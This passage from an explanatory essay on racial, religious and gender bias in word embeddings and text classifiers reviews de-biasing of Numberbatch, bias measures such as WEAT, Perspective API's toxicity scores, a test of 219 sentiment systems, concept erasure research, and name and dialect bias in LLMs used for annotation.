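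Schlender and Spanakis then applied further de-biasing to all three sets. One method, which dampens the unwanted directions without fully removing them, cut Numberbatch's WEAT score to 0.303. The projection method cut it to 0.004 but made the MAC result slightly worse. A third method raised the WEAT score to 0.836. Speer's de-biasing had evidently left religious associations that other methods could reduce, but a method that improved one measure could worsen another.

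The broadest comparison, *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020), ranked seven sets of vectors on four measures, using nine tests for ethnicity, nine for religion and seven for gender. For ethnicity, the 2019 Numberbatch came first on three measures and second on the other, but its margins were small. On the WEAT, it scored 0.46 and the runner-up, LexVec, scored 0.47. LexVec came last for ethnicity on the RNSB, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the measure. For religion, Numberbatch ranked between first and fourth. The four measures gave largely similar rankings for gender, but much less similar ones for ethnicity and religion.

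Badilla and colleagues also compared the same vectors before and after debiasing, as Speer did. On a benchmark of word similarity and analogies, the original word2vec ranked third of seven sets, and the version from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction ranked fifth. Ranks do not show how much quality was lost, but the drop is consistent with the 1% loss Speer found. Across all seven sets, Badilla and colleagues found no clear relationship between fairness and quality. Numberbatch ranked first on the benchmark and near the top for fairness, so a user choosing among ready-made sets need not give up either.

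### What the subtraction leaves behind

All these measures start from a definition of bias and check whether an embedding meets it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked instead whether a program could still recover the bias after debiasing. They examined word2vec vectors debiased with the projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and GloVe vectors trained to push gender into a single coordinate that users can discard.

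They first took the 500 most "male" and 500 most "female" words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are about gender by definition. An algorithm then divided the 1,000 de-biased vectors into two clusters without using the male and female labels. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict whether another 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would get about half right.

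| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender leaning | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Subtracting one direction from a 300-dimensional vector leaves the other 299 unchanged, so most words keep their neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that learns from biased hiring decisions could use these similarities to disadvantage women without using the gender direction.

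However, some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered is ordinary meaning. The most "female" words in their list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most "male" include "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful set of vectors will group words about sport together, which alone would make the clusters partly follow gender. Their results show that gender information is still in the vectors, but they don't measure how much of it is prejudice.

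They studied only gender and did not test Numberbatch, but the objection very likely applies to Numberbatch's gender adjustment, which uses the same kind of projection. It applies differently to ethnicity, because Speer was trying to separate ethnicity from sentiment, not to make it unrecoverable. The tutorial shows that she only partly succeeded, since a new sentiment classifier trained on the adjusted vectors still gave the groups different scores.

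Speer accepted much of this criticism. When she released a new Numberbatch in 2019, she wrote on the ConceptNet blog that anyone who called algorithmic de-biasing insufficient was "very right", but that this was no reason not to do it. She also warned that one fairer component does not make a whole system ethical, and told users to test the outputs of their own systems. In a later post for Luminoso, she called the term "de-biasing" "somewhat overpromising" and recalled her worry that the tutorial's ending had been too satisfying. She now described the aim as stopping word embeddings from being one obvious source of prejudice, while others remained. This claim is much more modest than "There is no trade-off", and the evidence supports it better.

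Researchers have since tried to remove information more thoroughly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still use a projection, but they train it to make the whole distribution of vectors look the same for each group. One of their tests tries to remove gender from nearly 22,000 GloVe vectors. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Removing more hides the group better but also discards more meaning. Saillenfest and Lemberger report better results than earlier methods but describe the general problem as still largely open.

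Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress each vector and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version plus a label for the group. Because the second network is given the label, the compressed version does not need to contain it, and the training penalises any statistical dependence between the compressed version and the label. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, no classifier can recover the group from the compressed version, which still keeps all the other information in the vector. In experiments on language-model representations of short biographies, their method hid gender better than competing methods at the same accuracy in predicting professions.

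The proof assumes that the group is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Simai and colleagues note that when the two are correlated, no method can completely remove information about the group and also preserve everything else worth keeping. Word vectors contain many such correlations. "Mexican" shares contexts with "illegal", but also with the names of dishes, cities and people. A program that could no longer tell which group the word refers to would have lost most of the word's meaning.

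## Does the problem reach real systems, and where should it be fixed?

Some readers told Speer that her tutorial described a non-problem, because nobody doing serious machine learning would build a classifier that way. She replied in August 2017 in a ConceptNet blog post titled *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*. She had typed her example sentences into Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective scores a comment by how likely readers are to perceive it as toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. News sites used it to help moderate comments.

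| Sentence | Perspective's toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

The names and cuisines come out in the same order as in the tutorial, but the percentages are hard to interpret. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores measure neither severity nor agreement among readers, so 21% does not mean that a fifth of readers would object. Researchers often counted a text as toxic only above a cut-off such as 0.7 (70%), and all six sentences score below that. A site that deleted comments above that cut-off would have kept all six, but a site that ranked comments by score would have treated the Emily and Shaniqua sentences differently.

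### A different cause from the tutorial's

Speer originally wrote that Perspective worked exactly like her classifier, using word2vec to determine what was bad. In April 2018, after hearing from the Perspective team, she added a correction saying that Perspective was not literally built on word2vec, though she maintained that it learned the same biases anyway. Her examples therefore show that a real product had the problem, but not that the cause was the one given in her tutorial.

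The team told Speer that Perspective had no inherent bias against non-white names. They said names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the program's vocabulary, while the typical white names were all in it. Speer's results fit this explanation, since she gives a single figure, 21%, for "Shaniqua", "Jamel" and "DeShawn", which would make sense if the program replaced every unfamiliar word with the same placeholder. The placeholder may have scored high because toxic comments contain many misspelled or disguised insults, which are also missing from any vocabulary. But the explanation is hardly a defence, since rare names are more common among Black Americans. It also doesn't explain the results for "Mexican" and "Islam", which are common words.

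A study by Jigsaw's own researchers, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), explains the common words better. It examined a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. "Muslim" was also twice as frequent in toxic comments as overall (0.2% against 0.1%).

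Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that the team had checked the human labels for accuracy before users found the problem. Such a check could easily miss it, because every label may be correct. The problem was that the training data contained too few harmless comments that mentioned these groups.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. To test the result, they inserted identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic, and measured how far the rate of false alarms for each term t was from the overall rate:

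Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The added passages reduced this sum by 29%. Adding 4,620 random passages instead of these increased the sum slightly, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The chance that a random toxic comment outscored a random harmless one fell from 96.0% to 95.9%.

Later versions of Perspective also improved. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first version, which performed poorly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", with the fifth, which performed much more evenly. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) calls Perspective unbiased because it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly for every identity term. That conclusion may be too strong, because a classifier can separate toxic from harmless sentences well within each group and still give one group higher scores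 throughout, as Dixon and colleagues demonstrated with simulated data. Their list of 51 identity terms also contained no first names, so their results do not show whether the repair reduced bias against names such as Shaniqua.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Researchers had come to depend on it heavily. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that measured online discussion with it, 29 that filtered training text for language models and 61 that evaluated such models. Some used it for both filtering and evaluation, which hides errors. If the filter wrongly removes African-American English, the model has less of it to learn from, and the same tool then scores that model well. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions.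 When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%.

### Two hundred sentiment systems

Perspective is one product, and it measures toxicity. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) answer the objection much more broadly in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They noted, citing Speer, that earlier work had looked for such bias only in simple sentiment systems built on ready-made embeddings. They then tested 219 entries by 50 teams in a 2018 competition. The entries rated tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall sentiment. Each team also had to run its system on a second set of texts, and learned only afterwards that this was a bias test.

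The test consisted of 8,640 sentences, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking", made from 11 templates. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used 20 African-American and 20 European-American names from Caliskan and colleagues' lists. They compared each system's average scores for the two groups of names in 144 contexts that were identical except for the name. Because they ran 438 significance tests, they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

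| Task | Entries | No significant difference | Higher for African-American names | Higher for European-American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Joy | 45 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Overall sentiment | 36 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Ratings differed significantly by race in 186 of the 219 entries (85%). In 151 entries (69% of the total), African-American names got more negative ratings, as expected from the tutorial. Ratings differed by gender in 167 entries (76%), most of which rated sentences about women higher for joy and overall sentiment, but also for anger.

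The average differences were small, at less than 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale for both race and gender. In the 29 entries that rated European-American names more positively, African-American names scored about 0.01 lower. The largest difference for gender was 0.34. But the race figures average over 20 names per group, which hides differences between individual names. Also, 140 of the 144 contexts contain an emotion word, while the tutorial's sentences contain none. The average gender gaps tended to be larger on sentences without emotion words, so a test on neutral sentences might also have found larger racial gaps.

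The organisers' baseline system offers some support for Speer's diagnosis. It used only word counts from the training tweets, without embeddings or lexicons. The differences in its scores between the two groups of names varied by less than 0.002, and its overall sentiment scores were more positive for the African-American names. The larger gaps in other systems may therefore have come from outside resources, such as word vectors. But this is a single system, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information about the others to isolate the cause.

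These systems were competition entries, not commercial products, and teams often submitted several. But their builders were trying to win on accuracy, and many used the same kinds of parts as the tutorial, so it isn't true that only a careless beginner would produce such a system.

### Change the data or the decision?

In April 2017, Speer distinguished two ways to fix such a system, which she nicknamed after one project at each company. "Microsoft-style" fixes change the data, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors. "Google-style" fixes accept the data as it is and correct the decision that affects people. For a program that approves loans, for example, a developer could require

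P(approved | group A, would repay) = P(approved | group B, would repay)

This rule, called equality of opportunity, requires equal treatment of people who deserve the same decision, whatever the program learned about their groups. Withholding race or gender from the program isn't enough, because other information can stand in for them.

Speer saw advantages in correcting both the data and the final decision. Changing the data once helps with many tasks, while correcting the decision lets a developer show that a particular outcome is fair. She doubted that many Google products corrected their decisions, since doing so takes continuous work. She advised anyone who controls a system from the source data to the final decision to do both.

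For text, correcting the decision is often difficult because the developer rarely knows who wrote a message or which group a name suggests. Speer proposes simpler corrections for sentiment. A developer could build a separate model to identify words that should have no sentiment, particularly names and groups of people, or someone could read through the inferred scores and set the inappropriate ones to zero. Speer liked the second option partly because it would make people look at their data.

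Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan objected to changing the vectors at all. They argued, in a draft announced on the Princeton CITP blog in 2016, that "bias is meaning", so removing it harms meaning. They used "bias" in a morally neutral sense that covers any association learned from culture, including the pleasantness of flowers. Some of these associations reflect facts. For example, they used the vectors of 50 occupations to accurately predict the percentage of women among American workers in each. Because an algorithm has no good way to distinguish such facts from prejudices, they proposed handling prejudice in a separate component.

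Bryson gave the example of text prediction on a phone. The phone learns from general usage which word is likely to come next, but it will never complete certain words, because its makers decided that a wrong guess would be too offensive.

The strength of this argument depends on how one defines "meaning". Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, commented under the Princeton post that "male" may be correlated with "doctor" but is not part of what "doctor" means. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use. On that definition, removing any association changes meaning, but it doesn't follow that the loss matters. For example, a sentiment program loses nothing useful when "Mexican" stops resembling "illegal".

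The Princeton post had called for a long-term research programme with ethicists and other experts. Schmidt (2016), a historian who had experimented with removing gender from word vectors, objected in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* that telling engineers to consult ethicists before changing embeddings would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He argued that nobody needs a professional ethicist to know that a job-recommendation engine should not favour men. He also considered word vectors too crude to deserve protection from such changes, as they are only a compressed table of which words occur together.

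Schmidt conceded that the two sides might disagree only about whether to adjust vectors before distributing them or when someone uses them. Researchers who study prejudice, for example, need the unadjusted version. But the timing matters a lot for the developers Speer had in mind, who download a standard file and add no safeguards. They would automatically get any adjustment made before distribution, but they would have to build a separate component themselves.

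### Do fairer vectors make fairer programs?

Adjusting the vectors can also backfire. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, predicted people's occupations from text and found that standard de-biasing could make the predictions more biased. They attribute this to the gender signal becoming less noisy. De-biasing leaves gender mainly in words such as "she", which presumably makes the signal easier for a classifier to use. A small change to the method reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy.

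Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the connection more systematically in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and used two methods to make more and less biased versions. One method removed some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text. The other adjusted the finished vectors, for instance by moving "she" closer to or farther from "housekeeper". For each version, they calculated a WEAT score, trained a complete program on the vectors and measured how much worse the program performed for one group than another.

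Some of the programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Others identified who a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." A biased program may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. If the WEAT were a good guide, programs with higher WEAT scores should have had larger performance gaps.

That happened reliably only for pronouns with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate. With fastText it disappeared. We see no overall relationship for English hate speech and no positive one for Spanish. Even the direction of bias could depend on the type of vectors. Before any adjustment, programs using fastText were correct 10 percentage points more often when they flagged hate speech against men than when they flagged it against women. Programs using word2vec were correct 4 points less often.

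Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test the application itself. But they did not study sentiment or African-American names, and their word lists did not always match the words that mattered in the application. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the words for their embedding tests from the application data and found moderate to high correlations between embedding and application bias metrics in some settings, but little or none in others.

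Embedding tests thus seem most useful when a program uses the tested words much as the test does. The tutorial is an extreme case because its classifier calculates a name's score directly from the name's vector. More complex programs also learn from labelled examples, which can add or hide bias. Numberbatch's low F-value is therefore good evidence about the tutorial's classifier but weak evidence about a hate-speech filter built on the same vectors. Speer urged readers with a different process to check it for prejudice, and these results make that check essential even for those who follow her other advice and switch to Numberbatch.

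### Names in current models

Many systems now use models that turn a whole passage into one vector, instead of averaging separate vectors for its words. *What is in a name?* (2025) shows that names can still have a surprisingly large influence. Its opening example compares three short stories using two OpenAI embedding models. Stories that shared names scored as more similar than stories that shared a plot, with similarities of 0.826 and 0.755 in the smaller model and 0.808 and 0.741 in the larger. This example does not test for ethnic bias, but it shows that a search for similar texts could be sensitive to people's names even when they are irrelevant. The paper proposes anonymising the text before embedding it.

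Language models can also rate text directly. Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. He inserted names into 211 short biographies, using 40 names for each of five ethnic groups, and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described. The models gave about 4 million answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often they answered "yes" when the same biography had a name from each minority group instead of a white name. The number in brackets is how many models differed in that direction.

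| Names | More often "yes" | Less often "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | hireable +3.1 (19), gossipy +1.9 (18), aggressive +1.2 (18) | self-disciplined −6.0 (18), warm −2.3 (18) |
| Asian | intelligent +4.3 (17), creative +2.6 (15) | sociable −4.0 (18), confident −3.6 (18), self-disciplined −3.1 (19) |
| Hispanic | intelligent +3.6 (17), poor +2.2 (18) | self-disciplined −2.8 (17), good communicator −2.8 (17) |
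| Arab | hireable +7.6 (19), emotional +1.9 (16) | self-disciplined −2.6 (18), warm −2.4 (16) |

These results only partly match the tutorial's. Black names again attract some negative judgements, but no group is judged worse on everything, and Arab and Black names have an advantage on hireability in every model. The gaps are modest, perhaps because a biography contains much more information than "My name is Shaniqua".

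Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group (4%) gave statistically significant results. The hireability advantage for Arab names was significant in 12 models, the lower self-discipline scores for Black names in 7, and the aggression result in only one. The case for the smaller effects is that so many models leaned the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models were given the same names and biographies. If the Black names happened to suggest a different age or social class, for example, this could have pushed all 19 models in the same direction.

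Bhetwal and colleagues also found that, across 300,000 answers from small open models, gender had the largest effect on which name a model chose, followed by age, popularity and then race. The results depended heavily on the sentence used.

Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models not to rate Black applicants' names lower, the best-known form of bias, and overcorrected. A second experiment supports this. He wrote each of 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, keeping the content the same. All 19 models rated the dialect speakers as less hireable, by 30 percentage points on average, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. Eighteen rated the dialect texts as more toxic, an error researchers had also found in Perspective. A developer who tested these models only by swapping names in job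 applications would have found no disadvantage for Black applicants.
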